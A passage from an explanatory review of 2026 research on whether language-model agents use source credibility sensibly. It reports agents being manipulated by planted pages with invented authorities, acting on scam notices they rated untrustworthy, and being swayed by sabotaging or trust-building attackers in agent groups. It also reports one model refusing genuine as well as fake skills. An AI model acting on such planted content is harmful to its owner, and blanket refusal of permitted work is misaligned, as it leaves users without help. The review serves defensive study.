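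On a forum, the rule would also remove much of what makes peers useful. An independent agent that has tried the converter would not be authorised to recommend it or to warn that it steals passwords. Louck and colleagues suggest naming recognised security teams as authorities so that their warnings get through. To let through ordinary users' experiences as well, the platform would have to decide which agents are reliable enough to report on other people's packages.

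## Do language models use information about a source sensibly?

Even if the platform decides which agents are reliable and shows a trust score beside each post, the score protects the bookkeeper only if it changes what her assistant does. Several teams have tested how models respond to information about a source by changing the stated source of a text while keeping the text the same.

### Whose claims models accept

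Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers measured how adding sources changed the probability a model gave each answer. The sources were invented too, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about real ones.

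Every model favoured a table with a source over one without. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media accounts. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

These preferences are reasonable, but they were easy to overturn. The team paired a government table with a conflicting social media table, then showed the social media table twice under the same account name. All 13 models then favoured the social media version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 gave it a probability below 4%, although the prompt gave no way to tell which table was correct.

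Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, used mostly real sources. They asked 12 models which of two news articles, with the same meaning but different publishers, had higher journalistic standards, and ran similar tests with research papers and online shops. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with each other. Some of these preferences suited the subject. For example, models chose papers labelled with a leading medical journal 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision.

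The models handled credentials less consistently. When the team replaced publishers' names with follower counts, GPT-4.1-Mini favoured sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but tended to favour those with more when choosing between articles. Models also responded differently to "established in" a given year than to the equivalent age in years. Only the h5-index, a citation measure for journals, had a consistent effect. On Moltbook, even a consistent preference for popular accounts would help little, because karma there is almost unrelated to the quality of what an agent writes.

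Models can also fail to recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues found that models link a source's different names mainly when they look alike. They warn that impostors could exploit this with lookalike names, but they didn't test such an attack.

### When the source outweighs the content

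An agent's preference for certain sources harms its owner most when it leads the agent to pass over a better item. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, using 4,822 requests with specific requirements. They classed a source as preferred or dispreferred by whether a model selected its items more or less often than other sources' items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the page.

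They then looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a dispreferred source, the agent selected the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). It did so 2% of the time when the sources were swapped, and 19% of the time when both sources were neutral.

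Part of this gap could reflect qualities that the listed requirements didn't cover, because the researchers used the same runs to classify the sources. So they also swapped the source labels on pairs of items and kept everything else fixed. Models still chose an item more often under the preferred label, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points depending on the model and the type of search, with the largest effects in shopping.

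Training can create such a preference. The team invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. If one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. They had learned a shortcut that was usually right in training, and they kept using it when the shop's name no longer indicated which product was better.

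### Deference to experts, real or invented

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about short texts, general reasoning and ethics. In the prompt, they told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half of the time, regardless of who had supposedly given it. The table shows how often the models were wrong on their own, and how often they followed nine others who were wrong.

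| Questions | Wrong with no outside opinion (range across models) | Followed nine wrong language models | Followed nine wrong experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Ethics | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. In a second experiment, a human and a language model gave opposite answers. The models rarely changed their original answer, but when they did, they moved towards the human's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the human was described as an expert, and only 28% to 40% if the human was described as a friend. An agent that wants to influence other agents therefore has a reason to claim to be passing on a human expert's opinion.

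The right amount of deference depends on whether somebody has checked the experts' credentials, so the models' deference wasn't simply irrational. If nine experts judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their agreement favours an answer by 4⁹ to 1, or about 262,000 to 1. A reader who believed the prompt should almost always follow them, and by that standard the models deferred too little. But they deferred far too much if anybody could have typed the words "nine experts". The text of a prompt alone can't establish whether somebody checked. In this experiment the user vouched for the experts, which is better evidence than a claim in a stranger's post.

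Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested the effect of invented credentials. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the top search results with pages that promoted a chosen product or service. An attack succeeded if the agent's answer recommended that product or service. Hidden instructions to the agent succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on average, but false evidence succeeded much more often. A single page that posed as an institution succeeded in 14.2% of cases, three apparently independent pages in 24.8%, and an invented authority with two further pages citing it in 37.2%.

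Overall success rates ranged from 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. The team also varied the number of pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. One page succeeded 39% of the time, two different pages 55% and three 77%, but extra copies of the same institutional page made little difference. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of repetition that Schuster and colleagues found, but their models had only two tables as evidence, while Gemini 3 Flash saw the copies among other search results and could search again. Both results favour an attacker with many accounts, who can repeat a claim and also make it appear to come from different sources.

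One of their smaller tests resembles the bookkeeper's situation. The team asked models for OpenClaw skills to handle ten kinds of sensitive task and planted three pages recommending a skill that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it all ten times and supplied the installation command, although only 0.8% of the attacks in the main test had succeeded against it. In a follow-up with 18 cases across three skill ecosystems, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 invented skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none in either test.

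Claude's result looks less impressive given its answers when the search results contained no planted pages. It gave no useful answer in any of the ten OpenClaw cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills altogether. Because it refused both genuine and invented skills, its caution didn't show that it could tell them apart. The test was small, and the models only recommended installations without carrying them out.

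### Distrusting a message and acting on it anyway

A low score could change what the assistant says about a package without changing whether the assistant installs it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both how credible models rated false notices and whether they acted on them. The researchers wrote 196 such notices, some demanding passwords or payments and others announcing changes of schedule or location. Each of five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, web forms, messages and calendars. The researchers counted an action as harmful if the model issued an essentially complete tool call with the harmful details, such as a one-time passcode.

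A test of whether lower credibility reduces harm used 395 messages, including real scam texts and false claims from archives. GPT-4o added signs of a scam to them, such as spelling mistakes and urgent wording, but kept the same claims and requests. The last column of the table covers the original 196 notices and shows how often each model acted on those it had rated 3 or lower.

| Model | Average rating, before and after | Harmful actions, before and after | Acted despite a rating of 3 or lower |
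|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.97 → 1.68 | 77% → 72% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.47 → 1.43 | 87% → 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.32 → 1.92 | 98% → 98% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.00 → 1.36 | 77% → 68% | 67% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 1.41 → 1.02 | 28% → 21% | 27% |

Ratings fell by 0.40 to 1.40 points, but no model's rate of harmful action changed by more than 8.4 percentage points. The drop in harmful actions was statistically significant for both Gemma models and Gemini. Qwen took the harmful action almost every time regardless, and the result for Llama was inconclusive.

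The models already distrusted most of these messages and the scam signs only made them more distrustful, so the small change is less surprising. A model that ignores its own rating of 3 may well ignore a rating of 2. The experiment didn't test a fall from high to low credibility, and it changed the wording rather than the sender's reputation. The last column is more worrying, because four of the five models usually did what they were asked even when they had just rated the notice as untrustworthy.

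The user's request partly explains this. When users only forwarded a message with the necessary details and left the decision to the model, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level. Among notices rated 3 or lower, they fell from 67% to 27%. Correct actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become less likely to act in general, not better at recognising which notices were genuine. The bookkeeper's case falls between these conditions because she asked for a converter but not for this particular package.

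The kind of action also mattered. Gemini refused every request for a password or payment but acted on 48% of the false schedule and location notices, even though it had rated them only 1.70 on average. Gemini could not have checked some of these notices with the information available, so acting on them was not always a clear error. But a model that recognises a suspicious payment may still install a suspicious package if the installation looks routine.

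### Does an "untrusted" label change what an agent does?

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied labels like those a platform might attach to a post. Each of their 450 tasks had one correct next action, determined by trusted information in the prompt. They added a statement that pointed to a different action and labelled it as coming from either a trusted current source or an untrusted external one. They also gave the models a written policy stating which sources could determine the action.

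Across five open-weight models, changing only whether an added statement was marked trusted or untrusted changed the chosen tool or detail in 5.4% of cases, compared with 1.7% when the statement supported the correct action. Most changes in the first group were improvements. The models made errors in 6.7% of cases without the statement, 12.2% when it was marked trusted and 9.5% when it was marked untrusted, so the untrusted mark prevented only about half of the errors that the statement would otherwise have added.

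Without the written policy, the error rate was 15.9% with a trusted mark and 14.9% with an untrusted one, so the mark helped little on average unless the prompt also explained what it meant. The policy's effect varied widely between models. For a Mistral model, it cut the error rate with untrusted statements from 20.8% to 2.7%, but it made no clear difference for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose rate stayed near 28%.

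Sometimes unauthorised information changes a model's answer only when better information is missing. In one task, the user had approved two bags for a flight, while an old preference said four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. Without the user's approval, it chose four, and without the old preference as well, it chose two again. Such cases made up 2.4% of comparisons. These tasks deliberately mixed good and bad information, so the rates don't predict how often deployed agents fail. The bookkeeper's assistant may be in a worse position, because it has no trusted source that names the right converter.

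### What reduces the problem

Telling a model in general terms to be fair does little. Khan and colleagues had models choose among news articles on 3,855 events and instructed them not to favour any source. The models' preferences stayed about the same and sometimes grew stronger. Song and colleagues told shopping agents that a product's source had no relation to its price, but this changed how often they chose the preferred source by at most 1.3 percentage points.

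Specific instructions worked better. When the prompt said that the less preferred shop was usually cheap, selection of the preferred shop fell by 7 to 23 points. But this replaces one assumption with another, and the designer has to know the direction of the model's bias. Chen and colleagues added advice to examine sources and compare them, which reduced successful attacks from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

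Warnings can also stop useful work. A short warning about fraud reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 points in four of the five models that Kanaan and colleagues tested. For Gemini, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but correct actions on genuine requests also fell, from 89% to 48%. Harmful actions rose by 15 points on average when the researchers did not ask for a credibility rating, so tests that ask for one first may make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary use.

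Another approach is to change what the model sees. When Song and colleagues hid web addresses and source names, models' preference for some sources over others weakened but didn't vanish. When they supplied a missing price, the same for both products, models chose the preferred source less often, by 3 to 28 points, apparently because they had been inferring the price from the shop's name. By analogy, an assistant that is shown what permissions a package requests has less reason to infer the package's safety from its publisher's fame.

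Training produced some of the largest improvements. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models to refuse false notices and carry out genuine ones. On real attacks, harmful actions by Llama-3.1-8B fell from 78% to 27%, with almost no loss of correct actions. For Gemma-2-9B they fell from 87% to 16%, but correct actions also fell, from 98% to 84%. When the researchers omitted the credibility question, the trained Llama model still acted harmfully in 71% of cases and the trained Gemma model in 44%. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model by combining training with a prompt about credibility. An owner who rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way. Nobody has shown that these gains hold against an attacker who adapts.

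### When to show a score and when to enforce it

None of these experiments gave an agent a real reputation score for an unknown peer and then let it act on that peer's forum post. The search tests come closest, because the agents read pages by strangers and chose among them. In the other tests, the source was a line of text in a prompt, and the user often vouched for it or requested the action. Many of the models are also small or more than a year old. Still, the direction of the results is consistent enough to guide a designer. Models respond to information about sources, but too unevenly for an owner to rely on this when a single mistake would be serious.

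Software outside the model should therefore enforce any rule that protects against serious loss. The bookkeeper can accept about one bad package in 200 if the converter gets full access. A program can block the installation if the publisher's score doesn't meet that threshold, just as it can enforce an integrity label. If the assistant only reads the score, it may lower its opinion of the package and install it anyway. The program would still allow a package whose publisher had a forged reputation.

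Showing the model a score makes more sense once every remaining option is acceptable. Suppose five converters have passed the program's checks and will run in a sandbox. The assistant can then weigh each publisher's record against features, price and how well the converter handles scanned invoices, which is hard to do with a fixed rule. If it gives too much weight to a famous name, the bookkeeper gets a slightly worse converter, but her passwords are still safe.

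The platform also has to control how the score reaches the model. Its software should look up the score and put it in a field that the sender can't edit, with a plain explanation of what the score measures and which decisions it may influence. It can also remove unverified titles, follower counts and claims of expert support from the post. Before the model reads any recommendations, the software should group those from accounts known to share an owner. It is better to leave out scores that carry no useful information, such as karma.

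To test this arrangement, the bookkeeper or her software supplier would have to plant harmful and legitimate offers in a test environment and count how many of each the assistant installs. Legitimate offers are needed because an agent that refuses everything would pass a test with harmful offers alone. Asking the assistant whether it trusts a post is a poor substitute. A result for one model and one agent program may not apply to another combination. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, OpenClaw's default set-up raised the success rate of forged institutions against Gemini 3 Flash from 27% to 59%, but lowered it for the other two models tested.

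## Does weighting peers by trust protect groups of language-model agents?

The bookkeeper's assistant could ask several agents about the invoice converter and give more weight to the ones it trusts. But agents that discuss a question read each other's answers, so one dishonest agent can change what the honest ones say. Researchers have tried several ways to limit that influence, all in laboratory experiments with small groups of agents.

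### How one agent sways a group

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analysed such discussions with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists have used since 1990 to study how people revise their opinions in groups. An agent's opinion is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. After each round of discussion, its new opinion is

*γ* × first opinion + (1 − *γ*) × [*α* × current opinion + (1 − *α*) × peers' opinions].

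Here *γ* sets how firmly the agent holds to its first opinion, and *α* how slowly it moves away from its current one. The last term is an average of the peers' opinions, weighted towards trusted peers.

Suppose five honest agents have a *γ* of 0.1 and an *α* of 0.5, and share a group with an attacker whose opinion never changes. If they weight all peers equally, the attacker's opinion eventually makes up 47% of each honest agent's opinion. If they cut the attacker's weight from 0.2 to 0.05, its share falls to 18%.

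When *γ* is 0, the attacker eventually wins completely unless its weight is exactly zero, so reducing the weight to any value above zero only delays the takeover. Trust scores therefore work best for agents that also keep some confidence in their own first answers, though agents that are too stubborn can't learn from honest peers.

The researchers asked agents to report their probabilities over ten rounds, then fitted this formula to the reports. The language models don't calculate with it themselves. The formula explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the type of question. It also predicted the last three rounds fairly well from the earlier ones, although opinions had often nearly settled by then.

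In the attacks, one agent received a wrong answer and an instruction to keep defending it. The questions tested common sense or asked which software tool suited a request. Abedini and colleagues counted how often the attacker turned an honest agent from a right answer to a wrong one, using only questions that every honest agent got right without an attacker. In groups of six where everyone could talk to everyone, this happened 33% of the time. The rate was 65% when the attacker was at the centre of a star, where the other agents could hear only the attacker and so had no better peer to favour. It was 24% when the attacker was at the edge of the star.

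### Weights based on test questions

The group's owner set the weights by testing agents on questions with known answers, checking the first answer each agent gave before reading anyone else's. Software then wrote a weight, such as 0.65, beside that agent's messages in its peers' prompts. The prompts included instructions to rank peers by weight, add up the weights behind each answer and follow the most trusted side instead of the majority. The weights and instructions are much more explicit than a source label alone, which models often ignore.

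The team tried two ways of calculating the weights:

- **Warm-up:** Agents first answer ten test questions. Each agent's weight is the square of its accuracy, so 80% correct gives 0.64, and the weight never changes afterwards.
- **Occasional updates:** Every agent starts at 0.5. The owner then checks a random 20% of the real questions and adjusts the weights after each check. Agents cannot predict which questions count.

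The tests used five models from 2025 and early 2026. Occasional updates reduced the attacker's success rate for four models, for example from 22% to 5% for Qwen3-235B and from 49% to 35% for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model. For MiniMax-M2.5, the rate rose from 10% to 16%, although the paper describes the decrease as consistent across all models. The warm-up worked better against this simple attacker and reduced its success rate for all five models, to between 2% and 21%.

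### Checking each message as well as the record

An owner usually asks agents for help because the answer is unknown, so test questions can cover only part of the work. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the quality of each answer without knowing the correct one. It is for multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, may revise their answers after reading each other's, and then combine them into one. MiniRep handles the last step:

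1. It scores each answer by how far the other answers agree with it, and by the verdict of a small language model that the team trained to recognise correct answers.
2. A second program looks for signs of manipulation, such as text that tries to override instructions or falsely claims that everyone agrees. MiniRep can flag up to 30% of the agents on suspicion.
3. It adjusts the weight from each agent's past record. Above-average answers gain weight and suspicious ones lose it. A flagged answer of typical quality keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its original weight, however good the agent's record is.
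4. It limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. Three equally trusted copies together count only 1.11 times as much as one.
5. It combines the answers of a selected group, seven out of ten in the experiments, and then updates every agent's record. A fall in quality changes the recent score almost four times as fast as an equal improvement.

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and recognising emotions in text. The seven types of attack included agreeing on one wrong answer and making small changes to correct ones. In the main tests the agents did not debate, so the attackers could vote for wrong answers but not persuade the other agents.

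On the emotion task, attacks cut the accuracy of a plain majority vote from 18.5% to 10.7%, while MiniRep's accuracy fell only from 21.8% to 21.2%. However, MiniRep also used a different rule for combining labels on this task. The beta reputation system, which counts good and bad outcomes, did nearly as well, falling from 21.5% to 19.6%.

MiniRep had its clearest lead in mathematics, with 62.0% correct under attack compared with 54.4% for the best of seven alternatives. It also led by 7.5 percentage points without attackers, so much of its advantage probably comes from recognising good answers. Attacks lowered MiniRep's accuracy in mathematics by 4.8 points and the beta system's by only 0.9. In programming, MiniRep's lead under attack was only 0.2 points.

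These measurements are evidence that MiniRep can withstand attackers who make up 30% of a group, but they do not prove that it can in general. With four attackers among ten agents, MiniRep could not flag all four on suspicion. If attackers formed a majority, agreement between answers would also count in their favour.

A majority has less influence if software judges each message separately. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed A-Trust, a method that does this by examining a model's attention weights. These weights determine how strongly each part of a text affects what the model calculates next. The team found that untrustworthy messages tended to attract more attention than sound ones, in patterns that depended on what was wrong with them.

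A-Trust checks six qualities: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and language quality. The researchers assembled more than 20,000 example messages, each either sound or faulty in exactly one of these qualities. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, processes a message in context, and A-Trust records the model's average attention in each of 32 parts of its network. Six simple classifiers use these numbers to estimate the probability of each fault. If any estimate is too high, A-Trust blocks the message. When factual accuracy is uncertain, it uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to check the claim with a web search.

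The table covers four agents running on Llama-3.1-8B and answering physics questions. The detection rates show the range across four types of attack. The last two columns cover one of these attacks, which alters an agent's messages so that the group refuses to answer.

| Malicious agents | Malicious messages detected | Refusal attack succeeded, undefended | Refusal attack succeeded, with A-Trust |
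|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 80.5–87.7% | 94.6% | 23.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 78.3–86.2% | 96.3% | 26.1% |
| 3 of 4 | 75.5–83.8% | 97.2% | 28.4% |

He et al. write that the refusal attack succeeded less than 25% of the time even with three malicious agents, but the rate they report is 28.4%. The other three attacks aimed to make the group answer wrongly. With one malicious agent, these attacks raised the error rate from 40% to between 64% and 75%, and A-Trust reduced it to between 47% and 49%.

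In the main tests, A-Trust detected 77% to 90% of malicious messages, while asking a language model to rate messages for the same six qualities detected only 50% to 68%. The filter also worked when the agents ran on the stronger GPT-4o and Llama still checked their messages. Its drawbacks were modest. It blocked 7% to 10% of messages on questions that the group answered correctly, and it raised error rates by one to four points when there was no attack.

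A-Trust checks messages for flaws, so it is suited to detecting attacks that produce wrong or confused answers. A post about the invoice converter could be clear, relevant, well written and accurate about everything the converter does for its users, but omit that the converter also copies their passwords.

### Attackers that wait until they are trusted

An attacker that knows how a group awards trust can behave well until it has earned enough to mislead the others. Abedini and colleagues tested an attacker that answered all ten warm-up questions correctly and then defended wrong answers. They assumed it knew when the warm-up took place, which they call the worst case. The table shows how often attackers turned honest agents to a wrong answer. The first column of figures is for the simple attacker in a group without trust weights.

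| Model | No trust weights | Warm-up only | Warm-up and occasional updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 46% | 17% |

With the warm-up alone, all five models did worse than without trust weights. The defence gave the attacker more influence than it could have gained by persuasion. An attacker with ten correct answers received a weight of 1, while an honest agent with eight received 0.64, and all agents had instructions to follow the more trusted side.

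Checking a random 20% of later questions repaired much of the damage, but the attacker still succeeded more often against three of the five models than it would have without trust weights. The attacker begins with the highest possible weight, and the updates lower it only after the attacker starts giving wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested MiniRep against attackers that answered honestly for the first 30 tasks and then attacked during the remaining 70. In one version all three attacked, while in the other, which ones attacked depended on MiniRep's current scores. They report eight such tests on programming tasks. MiniRep solved one to three more tasks out of 100 than the best alternative in five, the same number in two and three fewer in one.

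These differences are small, and the best alternative still solved 78 to 82 tasks, about as many as without an attack. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well MiniRep would work against an attacker that waited and then did serious damage. The team had also trained MiniRep's detectors on examples of both strategies, so a new strategy might be harder to detect.

He and colleagues did not test waiting attackers, but they argue that a good record would not help one because A-Trust checks every message regardless of who sent it. This is an advantage over frozen weights. Their second defence is slower because it removes an agent only if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions were flagged. It found every malicious agent in their tests, but those agents attacked persistently. If an agent sent one message per question and turned malicious after 20 clean ones, it could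 attack 16 times without being removed, and an agent that attacked on every second question could stay indefinitely.

### When agents know whom to distrust

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied whether agents make good use of accurate trust scores in repeated negotiations between five agents. In each of 20 games, the agents had to agree on five issues, such as a project's budget and location, and a deal needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Each game had at least one deal acceptable to all four honest agents, who could pass it without the saboteur's vote.

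After every game, each agent updated its own trust scores for the other four. It used the beta reputation system with evidence that the model reported, a fixed set of five behavioural measures, or criteria of its own choice. Agents carried only these scores into the next game.

The main tests used Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, two models from 2025. In the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. No scoring method was best for both models, but the beta system identified the saboteur at least 89% of the time in every version of that setting.

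Giving agents these scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals in any test. The researchers then added instructions explaining what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting. They also tried the same instructions with uninformative scores. The table shows how often negotiations ended in a deal when one honest agent was a hard bargainer and the agents chose their own criteria for trust.

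| Information given to honest agents | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Their own scores | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Their own scores, with instructions | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| Random scores, with instructions | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| The same score for everyone, with instructions | 49.0% | 31.0% |

Grok agents needed both informative scores and instructions to get the full benefit. When Sarker and colleagues kept the scores that Grok agents had formed without instructions and then added the instructions, agreement rose by 17 to 31 points, depending on the scoring method, so the improvement did not come from better scores. Adding instructions made no significant difference for Gemini, even though its scores were often more accurate. With two hard bargainers in the group, Grok's gains were smaller, at most 12 points, and Gemini did not improve significantly.

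Distrust can backfire even when it is accurate. The agents' reasoning shows that some honest agents correctly expected the saboteur to vote against a deal, concluded that the deal would fail anyway, and voted against it too. Their votes defeated deals that the four honest agents could have passed on their own. The instructions helped Grok mainly by making agents more willing to accept proposals from peers they trusted.

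The experiment measured cooperation, so more deals do not necessarily mean better protection from theft or false advice. Still, the result is another reason for the bookkeeper to have her software give the assistant instructions for using a score along with the score itself.

### From closed groups to open platforms

The four approaches rely on conditions that a company can often arrange for its own agents but that Moltbook does not provide.

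| | Test-question weights | MiniRep | A-Trust | Negotiation scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns trust? | The group's owner | The software that combines the answers | A monitor outside the group | Each agent |
| From what evidence? | First answers to test questions | Agreement, a trained checker's verdict and past scores | A separate model's attention to each message, plus web searches | Votes and statements in earlier games |
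| Are correct answers known? | Yes, for the test questions | Only when training the checker | No, but training needs labelled examples | No |
| Is membership closed? | Yes, 4 to 8 agents | Yes, 10 agents | Yes, 4 agents in most tests | Yes, 5 agents |
| Do attackers adapt? | Yes, some pass the warm-up honestly | Yes, some wait 30 tasks | Not in the tests | The saboteur hides its aim but keeps one strategy |

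Closed membership matters most, because it kept attackers from adding accounts or returning under new names. Abedini and colleagues found that attacks generally became less successful as they enlarged the group from four agents to eight, but every agent they added was honest. On an open forum, the attacker can supply most of the newcomers. If each new account starts with a weight of 0.5, 21 of them outweigh ten fully trusted agents. MiniRep's limit on copies of the same model would help only if the platform's operator knew which model each agent ran on. Zhang and colleagues assume a registry provides this information, but an attacker could register false details.

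Strangers also have no track record. The assistant could create one by asking the converter's publisher to process ten invoices that the bookkeeper has already entered by hand, but accurate results would not rule out a later theft, because a dishonest publisher would also want to pass the test. The test questions in these experiments have the same limit, since they only measure whether an agent answers correctly while it has reason to.

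Random checks are also too slow when a single action can do the damage. If an owner checks 20% of an agent's actions, an agent that turns malicious takes an average of four unchecked harmful actions before the first checked one. In a quiz, that means a few wrong answers, but if each action exposed the bookkeeper's passwords, losses could total $4,000, using her estimate of $1,000 per exposure.

Checking a message before the assistant acts on it is better suited to this risk. But even if A-Trust's laboratory rates carried over to skill packages, they would not be good enough for the bookkeeper. Suppose one package in 20 is malicious, and a filter blocks 80% of the malicious ones and 8% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 packages, 10 malicious and 874 harmless ones would get through. About one in 88 of these would be malicious, which is above her limit of one in 200 for a converter with full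 access. The real rates would probably be worse, because attackers can write package descriptions that have none of the faults A-Trust looks for.

Like reputation in general, weighting peers is more useful when mistakes do little harm. The assistant could ask several agents which of five sandboxed converters handles scanned invoices best, then try the top choice on a few pages. If the result is poor, it can give less weight to the agents that recommended that converter and try the next one.
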